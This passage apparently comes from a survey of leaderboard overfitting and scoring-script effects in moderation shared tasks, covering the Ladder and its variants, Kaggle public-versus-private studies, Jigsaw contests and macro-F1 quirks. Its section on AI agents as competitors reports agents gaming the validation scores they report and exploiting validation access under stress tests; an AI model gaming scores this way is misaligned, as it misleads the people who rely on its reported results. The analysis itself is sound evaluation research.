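According to the notes, the method raised the team's leaderboard score. The submissions came from successive rounds of training, so a prediction that kept rising may have reflected what the models had learned, and extending the trend would then also help on comments outside the public split. But if a submission scored higher by luck, extending the trend amplified that luck in the prediction for each comment. The notes don't compare public with private scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning and how much from luck.

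The public split was large enough to limit the damage. If the server had returned accuracy, a boosting attack with 400 random files on 19,000 comments would have reached only about 55%. This is only a rough guide, because the contest scored systems on how well they ranked toxic comments above harmless ones.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a scoring rule called the Ladder, which gives a team a new score only when it clearly beats its previous best. The organisers choose a step size η. For each submission, the server then does the following:

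1. It calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the last reported error rate by more than η, the server rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it.
3. Otherwise, the server repeats the last reported number.

With accuracies in place of error rates and a step of two points, a team might see this:

| Submission | Actual accuracy on 160 texts | Accuracy the team sees |
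|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 78% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 78% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 80% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 84% |

The team doesn't learn that its second submission was slightly better than its first, or that its fourth was slightly worse than its third. The boosting attack relies on these small differences.

The rule works because the reported error rate can change only a limited number of times. Each change lowers it by about one step, and it can't fall below zero. A team may submit thousands of files, but most of the scores it receives repeat the previous one, so it learns little from them. The possible sequences of scores are therefore few enough for the usual bound to cover them all.

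Blum and Hardt guarantee less than an accurate score for every submission. Two earlier papers, one of them co-written by Hardt, had already shown that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient method can provide accurate scores for much more than n² adaptively chosen submissions. The Ladder avoids this obstacle by promising only that the reported number stays close to the true error rate of the best submission so far. The largest gap between the two, which the paper calls the leaderboard error, is with high probability at most of the order of

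(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With ordinary scoring, the boosting attack can produce a leaderboard error on the order of √(k/n) for k submissions and n texts. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies that error by ten but barely changes the Ladder's guarantee. However, the guarantee is far too weak to help a task as small as POLAR. For 160 texts and 999 submissions, the full version of the theorem, with the best possible step size, guarantees only an error below about 68 points with 95% probability.

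The Ladder does much better against random files than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem has to cover the cleverest possible attacker. Even with no minimum step, 999 random files would set a new record only about seven times on average, since each record is harder to beat than the last. The attacker would therefore get about seven useful answers instead of 998. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the bias was no larger than the luck of the best random file would explain.

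That simulation used a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best text by text, and reports a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. If exactly one of the two systems is right on 10% of 160 texts, the required improvement is about 2.5 points, or four texts. A team with a real improvement of one point would see no change, but 160 texts are too few to reliably confirm an improvement that small.

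Blum and Hardt also recalculated the results of a Kaggle contest on photo quality with this version. The contest had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, 3,600 public test items and 8,400 private ones. Only the sixth and eighth places changed in the private top ten, and only the fifth to seventh in the public top ten. This is good evidence that the Ladder would have done little harm to the ranking. The original contest showed hardly any overfitting, though, so the result doesn't show that the Ladder would have improved the ranking.

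They explain such results by suggesting that honest teams may behave as if the Ladder were already in place. A team that uses the public score only to check whether a new system is clearly better than its previous best, and ignores small differences, learns little more from the score than it would under the Ladder.

### Attacks on small samples

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a way to overfit despite the Ladder when the public set is small. They worked on medical competitions, where patient data can be scarce, and used regression, in which a system predicts a number instead of a class. To ensure that any success came from overfitting, they shuffled the true answers so that no feature of the data could predict them.

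The "step-forward" attack starts by submitting one simple model for each feature. The Ladder reports a better score only when a model beats the previous best by enough, so the last model to improve the score uses a feature that happens to fit the hidden labels. The attacker keeps this feature, submits models that combine it with each of the others, and again looks for the last improvement. Each round builds on the current best model and can beat its score again, whereas random submissions soon stop improving the score under the Ladder.

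In a simulation with 1,000 features and about 40 public items, ten rounds cut the mean squared error on the public set to about 0.4. Always predicting the average would have given an error of about 1, which was also the expected error of the attacker's model on the final test set. The ten rounds required 9,955 submissions, ten times POLAR's allowance, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues assumed that the organisers set no limit. The attack also worked on real brain scans with shuffled answers from 628 people, about 200 of whom were in the public set. The overfitting grew with each round, and it was worse if the Ladder accepted smaller improvements.

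A moderation team is unlikely to submit 10,000 files, but a team that adds models to an ensemble one at a time and keeps each one that raises the public score fits the hidden labels in the same way on a smaller scale. The differences are that its models are better and it isn't trying to exploit the leaderboard.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues add noise to the score to weaken the attack. Their version, LadderBoot, draws b random samples with replacement from the public items, each the size of the public set, and reports the average score across them. With b = 1,000, the noise was too small to hide where the improvements occurred. With b = 10, the noise made the improvements hard to find and reduced the overfitting. For a system with 80% accuracy on 160 texts, ten samples would produce noise with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

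An attacker can average the noise away by uploading the same file many times, so the organisers would also have to reject duplicates or limit submissions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that a competition now allowing three submissions might safely allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot. They give these numbers only as an illustration and say the safe number for their methods remains an open question.

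They also solve a more practical problem for moderation tasks. The Ladder assumes that a score is an average over individual items, which is true of accuracy but not of macro-F1. A variant of their method repeatedly gives the items random weights, rescores the old and new submissions each time, and reports a new score only if the new submission scores higher often enough. This works with any metric, so organisers who rank by macro-F1 could use it.

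### The Shaky Ladder and the reusable holdout

Hardt's refinement of the Ladder, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to any new score it reports. Apart from logarithmic terms, its leaderboard error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), compared with n^(−1/3) for the Ladder. To halve the guaranteed error, organisers would need about 5.7 times as many labels with the Shaky Ladder and eight times as many with the Ladder. Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can do better than n^(−1/3) if every new score it reports is nearly exact, so the improvement depends on the noise.

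The proof relies on a stronger attack. Suppose some of the hidden texts are so easy that the attacker is sure of their labels. The attacker can deliberately get these wrong at first and then correct a few at a time. Each round of corrections raises the score enough to make the Ladder report a new one, which the attacker can use to learn something about random guesses on the other texts.

In Hardt's simulations, modest noise mostly neutralised a majority vote over random files. Converted to accuracy, the noise that worked best had a standard deviation of 1.5/√n, where n is the number of texts in the public set. That is 12 points on 160 texts and 4 points on 1,452, and honest teams could hardly compare their systems through so much noise. It also wouldn't fully stop a patient attacker. By the same calculation as before, if the server added this noise to every score but didn't use the Ladder,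 a vote over 998 random files would still reach about 74% on the 160 development texts.

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, compares a system's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets a noisy score. Because the answers depend very little on any single hidden item, the analyst can't use them to work out individual labels. The number of safe questions can be exponential in n, as long as the analyst's systems overfit no more than about n² times.

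This suits a laboratory that wants to protect its hidden data from its own repeated tests. It suits a shared task less well, because teams like those in POLAR upload labels for the development texts only, and the server would also need their predictions for the training texts. A second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions about the hidden data, such as whether a system's accuracy is at least 80%. A shared task could use it with any metric, including macro-F1, and without the training predictions. A team would learn almost nothing about the hidden labels as long as most answers were the expected ones, for example if it mainly asked whether its latest system had reached a target it was likely to reach.

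## How often does tuning to the public score change the result?

A deliberate attacker can push a public score far from the true score, but most teams submit the output of ordinary models. Kaggle keeps the public and private scores of these submissions, so researchers can check what tuning does in practice. Tuning may inflate the public score and may change who wins, but one can happen without the other. The order stays the same if every team's public score is two points too high, and chance alone can reorder leaders who are very close, even when nobody has overfitted.

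### 120 Kaggle contests

Roelofs and colleagues made the first large check of public scores in 2019. They selected classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions and one of five common types of score, which gave them 120. Of these, 34 used accuracy and 40 used AUC, the share of pairs of a positive and a negative item in which the positive one gets the higher score. (In the earlier example with ten posts, the model's AUC was 20/24, or 0.83.) The other 46 used one of two versions of log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, or a measure for ranked lists.

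If public scores are higher than private ones by more than chance would explain, adaptive overfitting is a possible cause. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores for all submissions in each contest, then for the top 10% by public score, where overfitting should be worst. For accuracy, they also calculated how often randomly splitting the same items would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

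In 33 of the 34 accuracy contests, private scores rose with public ones. Under heavy overfitting, public scores would have kept rising while private ones stalled. The pattern was less consistent among the top tenth of submissions. These scored about one point lower on the private split than on the public one in a contest on predicting insurance purchases, and about one point higher in a speech recognition contest.

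The comparison with random divisions found more large gaps than chance should produce, most often in the top tenth and least often among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would cause this pattern, but the calculation assumes every submission had its own random split, when they all share one. In the insurance contest, even the first submissions had too many large gaps, possibly because the two splits differed slightly from the start.

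Five accuracy contests had unusually large average gaps. The appendix by Roelofs and colleagues gives a likely cause for each:

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Separate stretches of sensor data in each split |
| Decoding the human brain | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people in the test data |
| Review sentiment (light version) | 400 | 100 | Very small test set |
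| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Very small test set |
| Text or non-text, level 2 | 90 | 210 | Very small test set |

All five exceptions were among the 13 accuracy contests that, by the appendix's figures, had fewer than 10,000 test items in total. None of the 19 larger contests was an exception, and no size was available for the other two. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. They don't count the five as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. On 100 private items, a system with 80% accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points, so a large gap can occur without tuning.

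A contest on voting outcomes might be the most useful case for small tasks, but its size is uncertain. It received 35,247 submissions, more than any other accuracy contest, and the gaps between its public and private scores were close to what chance would produce. The study's main text lists about half a million test items for it, but the appendix lists 1,392. If the appendix is right, there was almost no sign of overfitting even with that many submissions scored on a public split of 696 items.

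The appendix describes 14 more exceptions among the contests with other metrics. In most of them, the public and private items were of different kinds, or teams could tell them apart. In a contest on cancer treatment, a team found the first test set and its labels on a public website, and the organisers had to release a second test set.

This is good evidence that ordinary teams rarely overfit a large public split by much, but it is weaker evidence about moderation tasks, which often have small development sets and use macro-F1. None of the 120 contests used F1 in any form, and none was a Jigsaw toxicity contest. The contest that sounds most like moderation, The Hunt for Prohibited Content, had about 675,000 items in each split and wasn't an exception.

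Nearly all the contests in the study asked teams to upload predictions, a format Kaggle has since largely abandoned for contests that award medals. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) reports that 26 of these medal contests used uploads in 2016 and none had teams submit code to run on hidden data. In 2024, three used uploads and 24 used code. POLAR and ArGuard still used uploads in 2026.

### Jigsaw's toxicity contests

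Jigsaw's contests give a more direct comparison for moderation. In 2018, more than 4,500 teams tried to detect six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, in Wikipedia comments. The highest public score was an AUC of 0.9890, and the highest private score was 0.9885.

A team that finished in the top 1% listed the public and private scores of eight of its models in *Kaggle* (2018), a blog post about the contest. The two scores never differed by more than 0.0013. Seven models did slightly worse on the private split, which the team calls overfitting, though the private comments may have been a little harder. The eighth, a simple linear model based on word counts, did 0.0008 better. The final system, an average of two combinations of about 35 models, scored only 0.0003 lower on the private split.

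These gaps are tiny but could affect a team's rank. That system's private score was 0.9872, and a system with 0.9858 came 1,074th, so about a thousand places lay within 0.0014. The top-1% team missed a gold medal by 0.0002. In the forum thread *Kaggle NLP Competition*, a gold medallist says that choosing a final submission by cross-validation gained them 12 places on the private leaderboard.

The next contest, in 2019, had a very large public split, with 97,320 comments in the public test set and as many in the private one, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. In 2022, the public split was only 5% of the test data. The 2022 contest asked teams to rank comments by severity instead of giving each one an absolute toxicity label. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) notes that such labels are often tricky to assign.

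In *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (2022), the entrant who came 40th out of 2,302 reports that most of the top 50 finishers had climbed more than 1,000 places from their public rank. If public rank had been unrelated to private rank, about 55% of the top 50 would have been expected to climb that far. So for the eventual leaders, the public ranking may have predicted the final ranking little better than chance.

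The organisers had also supplied no training data, only a validation set, so teams trained on older toxicity data of their own choosing. In the 40th-placed entrant's experiments, systems that did better in cross-validation tended to do worse on the public leaderboard. Linear models did well on the leaderboard and badly in cross-validation, and large pretrained language models did the reverse. The entrant gave cross-validation three quarters of the weight and the public score one quarter. On the last day, the entrant added one linear model to the final ensemble, largely because of the public results, and estimates that this saved more than ten places. The public score was therefore a poor guide to final rank but still somewhat informative.

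This account can't separate the effects of tuning from those of a small and perhaps unrepresentative public split. Some of the teams that fell may have fitted their systems to those few comments, while others may have been average teams that scored well on them by chance. Either way, the public ranking was a very poor guide to the private one.

In 2025, Jigsaw asked teams to predict whether a comment broke a given community's rule. The training file had 2,029 rows, and the test set contained rules that didn't appear in it, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026). The team that came 15th, hasibirok0, Kinosuke and kfsky (2025), in *Jigsaw Agile Community Rules 15th Solution + α*, published both scores for each of its models:

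| Model | Public score | Private score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.920 | 0.914 | −0.006 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.914 | 0.906 | −0.008 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.909 | 0.901 | −0.008 |
| BGE-base | 0.903 | 0.895 | −0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.902 | 0.899 | −0.003 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.895 | 0.889 | −0.006 |
| E5-base | 0.887 | 0.877 | −0.010 |
| All seven combined | 0.932 | 0.927 | −0.005 |

Every score fell on the private comments, probably because they were harder and not because of overfitting. E5-base fell the most, though the team used it only to look up similar texts and never trained it. It is hard to overfit a model without training it. Only BGE-base and Qwen2.5-7B traded places in the ranking.

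The team's improvements on the public score also appeared on the private score. Training Qwen3-4B to predict that a comment complied with the rule, instead of that it broke the rule, raised both scores by 0.002. Training DeBERTa on synthetic examples first raised the public score by 0.0028 and the private score by 0.0035. This is only one team, and because it finished 15th, it is less likely than most to have been hurt by tuning to the public score.

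### AI agents as competitors

Software now does some of the tuning. NVIDIA reports that three language-model agents ran 850 experiments and helped win a Kaggle "playground" contest in March 2026. That is nearly as many as the 999 uploads POLAR allowed, so choosing the best of that many results on a small development set could greatly inflate the score.

Researchers often test such agents on MLE-bench, which is built from 75 Kaggle contests, including Jigsaw contests on toxic comments. For each contest, the benchmark splits the original training data into a new training set and private test set. It then grades the agent's submission and compares the result with the real contest's leaderboard to determine whether the agent would have won a medal.

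Agents, too, select systems by a validation score that differs from the final one. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing among an agent's candidates by test score, rather than validation score, raised the share of contests with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to reuse of the validation data and to agents that game the scores they report themselves. It adds that programming errors can also inflate a validation score.

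A better selection method could not recover all of those 9 to 13 points, because choosing by test score also picks the candidate that got lucky on the test set, which no method can do without seeing the test scores. The figure also isn't comparable to the one-point accuracy gaps on Kaggle, since a tiny change in score can win or lose a medal.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) provides stronger evidence of overfitting. In its stress tests, researchers gave agents access to individual validation items and told them to maximize the validation score. The agents found strategies that failed without that access. A shared-task team that gives an agent a labelled development set and the same instruction creates similar conditions, though the tests don't show how often agents behave this way under milder instructions.

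Even scores on the private part of MLE-bench may overstate how well agents would do in real contests. *KompeteAI* (2025) compared several agents on a subset of the benchmark and through official Kaggle submissions, and the comparable systems all won medals at a higher rate on the benchmark. This may be because the benchmark takes both its training and test sets from the old training data, while the real test set may come from elsewhere. For example, if the 2,029 training rows of Jigsaw's 2025 contest were split at random, both parts would contain the same rules, and the agent would not be tested on the unseen rules that made the real contest harder.

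### Inflated scores can leave the order intact

Inflated scores change a ranking only if some competitors gain more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tests this for contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. It compares 47 public language models on four benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with each question given in its original wording and as a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase, while a model that has the skill should do about equally well on both.

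They first tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correction for the difficulty of the paraphrases, models trained on the original test set scored an average of 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases. Models trained only on the legitimate training data showed no such advantage. On the mathematics benchmark, one model trained on test questions fell 17 places when the paraphrases replaced the original questions, so the method can detect a distorted ranking.

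For the 47 public models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A model gained clearly more than its peers in only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark. In a simulation, Xiao and Cheng had to give half the models an advantage of about 16 points on half the questions before the correlation fell below 0.97. They conclude that contamination among these models mostly raises all scores together. The models are older, such as Llama-3 and Qwen1.5, and the method would not detect a developer who also trained on paraphrases.

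This result may not carry over to a small moderation task. A rank correlation can stay high even when first place changes. If every model in a list of 47 swapped places with its neighbour, first with second, third with fourth and so on, the usual (Spearman) correlation would still be 0.997. That change would be minor for someone choosing a language model, but in a shared task it would give the prize to a different team.

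Teams in a shared task also differ less from one another than the 47 models do. The models range from small ones to one with 110 billion parameters, so many of the gaps between them are large. Teams often fine-tune the same few models on the same data and finish within a point of each other. One team may also have an advantage that others lack, such as a tuned threshold or an extra source of training data, which the winner of ArGuard's B1 found in AraSafe.

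### How thin is a winning lead?

BLP-2025, a competition on hate speech in Bangla, had an especially close finish. *SyntaxMind at BLP-2025 Task 1* (Riad, 2026) lists the top four micro-F1 scores in Subtask 1A as 0.7362, 0.7345, 0.7340 and 0.7331. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when each post gets exactly one label, so the winner led by 0.17 percentage points. In ArGuard's B2, the top two systems had macro-F1 scores of 0.790 and 0.788.

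Whether such a lead means anything depends on the posts where the two systems differ. If exactly one system is right on a share d of n test posts, the standard error of a small lead is about

√(d/n)

Suppose that d is 10%. The table treats all the scores as accuracies and assumes 10,000 test posts for BLP-2025, since Riad gives no test-set size:

| Task | Lead in points | Test posts | Standard error of the lead | Chance that the order reverses on a new test set |
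|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLP-2025, Subtask 1A | 0.17 | 10,000 (assumed) | 0.32 | 35% |
| ArGuard, B2 | 0.2 | 5,979 | 0.41 | 36% |
| POLAR, English, Subtask 1 | 0.6 | 1,452 | 0.83 | 30% |

The last column gives the runner-up's chance of winning on a new test set of the same size from the same source, assuming no other knowledge of which system is better. That chance is about one in three in each case. The true chance is probably closer to even in ArGuard and POLAR, because macro-F1 is usually noisier than accuracy. For the BLP-2025 lead to reach two standard errors, the test set would need about 138,000 posts, nearly four times the 35,522 in the dataset that Riad describes.

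A change between the public and private ranking is poor evidence of overfitting on its own. When many teams have similar scores, ordinary noise can reorder them even if no score changes much. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis for this reason.

A small gain from tuning can decide a contest. In the tests by Paschalides and colleagues, tuning the threshold typically gained nearly ten times the winner's lead in B2. The organisers' choices can matter as much. If they had not counted AraSafe's prompts about illegal activities as bullying, for example, the top two in B2 could easily have changed places.

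Still, a close finish doesn't make the whole ranking arbitrary. Under the same assumptions, the 15th team in BLP-2025's Subtask 1A was about seven standard errors behind the winner. Three of the top four teams in 1A also finished in the top five of Subtask 1B, which involved identifying whom the hate speech targeted. Their order changed, though, and the team that came fourth in 1A won 1B.

Recent Kaggle medals also help predict where entrants finish on the private leaderboard. Yao analysed 444,698 participations in contests that ended between 2018 and 2025. Before the release of ChatGPT, entrants who had won one medal in the past year finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher than entrants without one. Recent medals kept most of this predictive value after its release, when competitors could use AI tools. But in those later years, even Yao's best summary of medal histories explained only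 about 5% of the variation in final placings within a contest.

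## How do details of the scoring script change what is rewarded?

Two scoring scripts can both compute "macro-F1" and still rank the same systems differently. Organisers usually announce the metric by name, but the script also requires them to decide which classes to include in the average, what score to give a class with no true examples, and how to treat an item with no prediction. Any of these decisions can determine the winner when the top teams are a fraction of a point apart.

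### Two formulas with one name

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name for two different calculations. "Averaged F1" is the mean of the F1 scores of all classes, which is what ArGuard uses. "F1 of averages" first averages precision over the classes, then averages recall over the classes, and only then combines the two:

F1 of averages = 2 × mean precision × mean recall / (mean precision + mean recall)

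Take the system from the first section, which caught 12 of 20 hateful posts and raised 4 false alarms among 80 harmless ones. Suppose that a more cautious rival flags only nine posts, all of them hateful:

| System | Precision, hateful | Recall, hateful | Precision, harmless | Recall, harmless | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.905 | 0.950 | **0.797** | 0.800 |
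| Cautious | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.879 | 1.000 | 0.778 | **0.818** |

The original system scores higher on averaged F1, but the cautious one scores higher on F1 of averages. The cautious system misses more than half of the hateful posts, which lowers its F1 for that class. This weakness has less effect on F1 of averages, because that metric averages the recall of 0.45 on hateful posts with the perfect recall on harmless posts before combining recall with precision.

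Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if each class's precision equals its recall. The gap can approach 0.5. In their most extreme example, a classifier gets 200 items right and mistakes 10,000 items of one class for the other. Its averaged F1 is 0.02, but its F1 of averages is 0.505. They recommend averaged F1, and ask researchers to at least say which formula they use.

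Few organisers give the formula for their metric. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, checked 42 overview papers of classification tasks at SemEval and found a formula in only ten. He cites a team in a 2023 task that trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used F1 of averages. A team in that position may tune its thresholds for the wrong metric.

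Opitz also rescored a 2017 tweet sentiment task in which two systems tied for first place on mean recall. One of them would have come fourth among the eight leading systems if they had been ranked by averaged F1.

### Three memes with a tenth of the weight

In ArGuard's A2, averaged F1 gives the label "exclusion" a tenth of the weight, though only three test memes have it. Its F1 is twice the number of exclusion memes found, divided by the number flagged plus three:

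| Exclusion memes found | False alarms | F1 for exclusion | Contribution to macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.222 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

As in the earlier quota example, a single find without false alarms is worth more than the winner's lead of 0.029.

Mocking, by comparison, applies to 103 test memes. If a system has an F1 of 0.53 on mocking and flags about 103 memes as mocking, catching one more raises macro-F1 by about 0.0007. Catching one exclusion meme therefore raises macro-F1 about 70 times as much as catching one mocking meme.

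The first row of the table also shows that false alarms on the exclusion label don't lower a system's score as long as it finds no exclusion memes. A team that expects to score zero on exclusion can therefore flag the ten most suspicious memes at no risk, and gains 0.015 if one of them is right. Teams could not practise on the dev-test set, which Alam and colleagues report had no exclusion memes.

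### When a class has no true examples

If a class has no true examples and a system never predicts it, its precision and recall are both zero divided by zero. A script can count the class as 0, count it as 1 or leave it out.

Five of ArGuard's 15 meme labels never occur in the training data. Khelili and Abdeli read the official script and found that it leaves these five out, so A2 scores are averages over ten labels. The winner scored 0.419. If the winning system never predicted the five missing labels, the same predictions would have scored 0.279 under a script that counted each of those labels as 0, and 0.613 under one that counted each as 1. The ranking would stay the same if no team used those labels, but a reader comparing A2 with another task could misjudge which is harder.

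ChildSafeAds, the competition on advertising in YouTube videos, used a rule that can change the ranking. According to Bertaglia and colleagues, its script averages over the labels that occur in the true labels or in the predictions. The subtask on the type of offer has five labels, but none of the 504 development segments has the label "other". If a system never predicts "other", the script averages its F1 over four labels. Suppose that this average is 0.60. If the system now labels a single segment "other", the script adds a fifth label with an F1 of zero, and the score falls to

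4 × 0.60 / 5 = 0.48

The exact figure also depends slightly on the label the segment had before. Steigerwald and colleagues instead describe the rule as an average over the true labels only, in which case the stray prediction would barely lower the score.

The test set reversed the incentive because the correct label for one of its 503 segments is "other", so that label counted in every team's average. A stray prediction of "other" no longer added a class to the average, and finding the one true case could raise that average by up to 0.20.

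This probably explains the Nürnberg team's weak result on the type of offer, where its final entry came 0.203 behind the leader. That entry never predicted "other", so it scored zero on one of the five labels and could not have scored above 0.80 overall. Its score of 0.646 means it averaged 0.808 on the other four labels. The leader scored 0.850, so it must have found the "other" segment. If it did so without a false alarm, it averaged 0.812 on the other four, almost the same as the Nürnberg system.

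If the Nürnberg entry had also found that segment cleanly, its mean over the three subtasks would have risen from 0.708 to about 0.775, above the overall winner's 0.735. Missing this one segment out of 503 may therefore have kept the entry in third place instead of first.

Teams could work out that the test set contained an "other" segment. The organisers published a score of 0.1274 on the type of offer for a baseline that gave every segment the most common label, physical goods. Since the baseline's F1 on the remaining labels was zero, its F1 on physical goods must have been 0.1274 times the number of labels averaged. With five labels, including "other", that implies 235 test segments about physical goods, or 47%. With four, it implies 172, or 34%. The share in the training data was 48%, so five labels fits much better. Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline scores allowed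 teams to recover a class count, and that the leaderboard revealed that "other" was present.

### Posts with nothing to mark

Teams in SemEval's 2021 toxic spans task had to mark the words that make a post toxic. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a script that calculates F1 for each post from the individual characters marked, then averages over posts instead of classes. In "Youre an idiot.", the true span is the five letters of "idiot". A system that marks "an idiot" gets five of its eight characters right, for an F1 of 2 × 5 / (8 + 5) = 0.77.

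Some posts have no true span, because no majority of annotators agreed on any particular words. One example is "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." For these posts, the script gives 1 to a system that marks nothing and 0 to a system that marks anything, whether it highlights only "trash" or the whole sentence.

This makes it worth leaving a post blank surprisingly often. Let q be the probability that a post has no true span, and f the F1 that the system expects on the post if it does have one. Marking nothing earns q on average, and marking the best guess earns (1 − q) × f. Leaving the post blank is therefore better whenever

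q > f / (1 + f)

For f = 0.7, the cut-off is 0.41, so the system should sometimes mark nothing even when it considers a toxic span more likely than not.

Most teams seem to have missed the chance to gain points on posts without spans. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that many systems "seemed determined to tag some spans" and that teams found their systems performed extremely poorly on posts without any. The test set has 2,000 posts, so getting one more of these right adds 0.05 percentage points to the score. The top two teams scored 70.83% and 70.77%, so two such posts could have changed the winner.

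The rule also makes scores depend on how many posts have no span. If 90% of posts had none, a system that never marked anything would score 0.90. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) keeps the rule for single posts but averages toxic and non-toxic texts separately before combining the two averages, because the proportion of toxic texts differs between datasets. If the non-toxic texts are the ones without spans, that system would score 0.50. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a study of toxic comments in software reviews, also reports separate results for the two groups.

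### Missing and misplaced predictions

A script also needs a rule for items a team leaves out. If it scored only the items with predictions, teams could skip the hard ones. In the earlier example with ten posts, a team could omit the five with scores between 0.3 and 0.8, label the other five correctly and get a perfect macro-F1. ChildSafeAds prevents this by giving zero credit for a missing prediction.

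Even then, a blank may lower the score less than a wrong answer. If the script treats a blank as "no label", the true class loses some recall, but no other class gets a false positive. By the half-F1 reasoning for thresholds, answering raises the expected score only if the most likely label has a probability above half its current F1. This is almost always true with two classes, but with five, the most likely label might have a probability of only 0.35. If the system's F1 on that label is 0.80, leaving the item blank would be better.

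Teams can also lose points by accident. One team in the toxic spans task submitted its predictions in the wrong order and scored 7.33%, below a baseline that marked characters at random. In the right order, they would have scored about 54%. In the forum thread *SemEval-2020 Task5*, from a task on counterfactual statements, a participant reports that the server's script crashed while calculating F1 because precision and recall were both zero, an error the participant had not run into offline.

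### Reading the script and playing to it

A team that reads the script to check the file order, the valid labels or the formula is making sure its score reflects its system. Khelili and Abdeli did this when they established which labels counted. A team plays to the script if it gives an answer it doesn't believe because of how the script handles a special case. One example is flagging ten memes as exclusion because the label's F1 can't fall below zero.

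In the toxic spans task, the cut-off for returning an empty answer is partly a legitimate design choice and partly tuning to the score. The task asked for an empty answer where no span could be found, so every system needed a rule for when to give one, and that rule can be applied to a single new post. But the exact cut-off depends on how the script scores empty answers, and would change if the organisers gave them less credit. Uploading an entirely blank file to learn the share of posts without spans would be harder to defend. The organisers allowed up to ten scored submissions a day on the test set in the first week, so a team could easily have done this.

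In ChildSafeAds, the team thylinao came second with a mean score of 0.726, but three of its labels had been set by hand. Without them, the system scored 0.654, which would have put it sixth. The difference of 0.072 in the mean corresponds to 0.217 in a single subtask. The one "other" segment was worth about that much, so it was probably among the three. The team disclosed the hand-set labels, and the organisers left the entry in second place with both scores in the results table.

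## Does a higher score mean better moderation?

A system can win a shared task without luck or tricks and still be the wrong choice for a platform. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful posts than platforms do. Macro-F1 combines missed harmful posts and false alarms into one score without accounting for how serious each kind of error is. The posts in a test set also come from one period, and the insults people use keep changing.

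### One system at several base rates

Khelili and Abdeli published the confusion matrix of their system for ArGuard's A1, the subtask on hateful memes:

| | System says hateful | System says not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful | 104 | 44 |
| Truly not hateful | 59 | 293 |

The system found 70.3% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the harmless ones. Of the 163 memes it flagged, 64% were hateful. But 29.6% of all the test memes were hateful, and on a platform the base rate, the share of harmful items in the stream that a classifier actually sees, is usually far lower. If a system flags a share h of the harmful items and a share f of the harmless ones, and the base rate is π, then

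precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

If 1% of memes were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, then among 10,000 memes the system would flag 70 of the 100 hateful ones and 1,659 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

| Base rate | Share of flagged memes that are hateful | False alarms per hateful meme found |
|---|---|---|
| 29.6% (test set) | 64% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 32% | 2 |
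| 3% | 11% | 8 |
| 1% | 4% | 24 |
| 0.3% | 1.2% | 79 |

If 1% of memes were harmful, the system's macro-F1 would fall from 0.760 to 0.492, slightly below the 0.497 a system would get for flagging nothing. To keep 64% of its flags correct, it would have to flag only 0.4% of harmless memes instead of 16.8%.

The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful. Everyday memes may be easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test set, or the system may misclassify them more often, as apparently happened with everyday questions in ArGuard's B1. A platform could also raise the threshold and accept more misses. The 4% therefore only illustrates the arithmetic, and measuring how a system would do in practice requires a random sample of real posts.

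### A random day on Twitter

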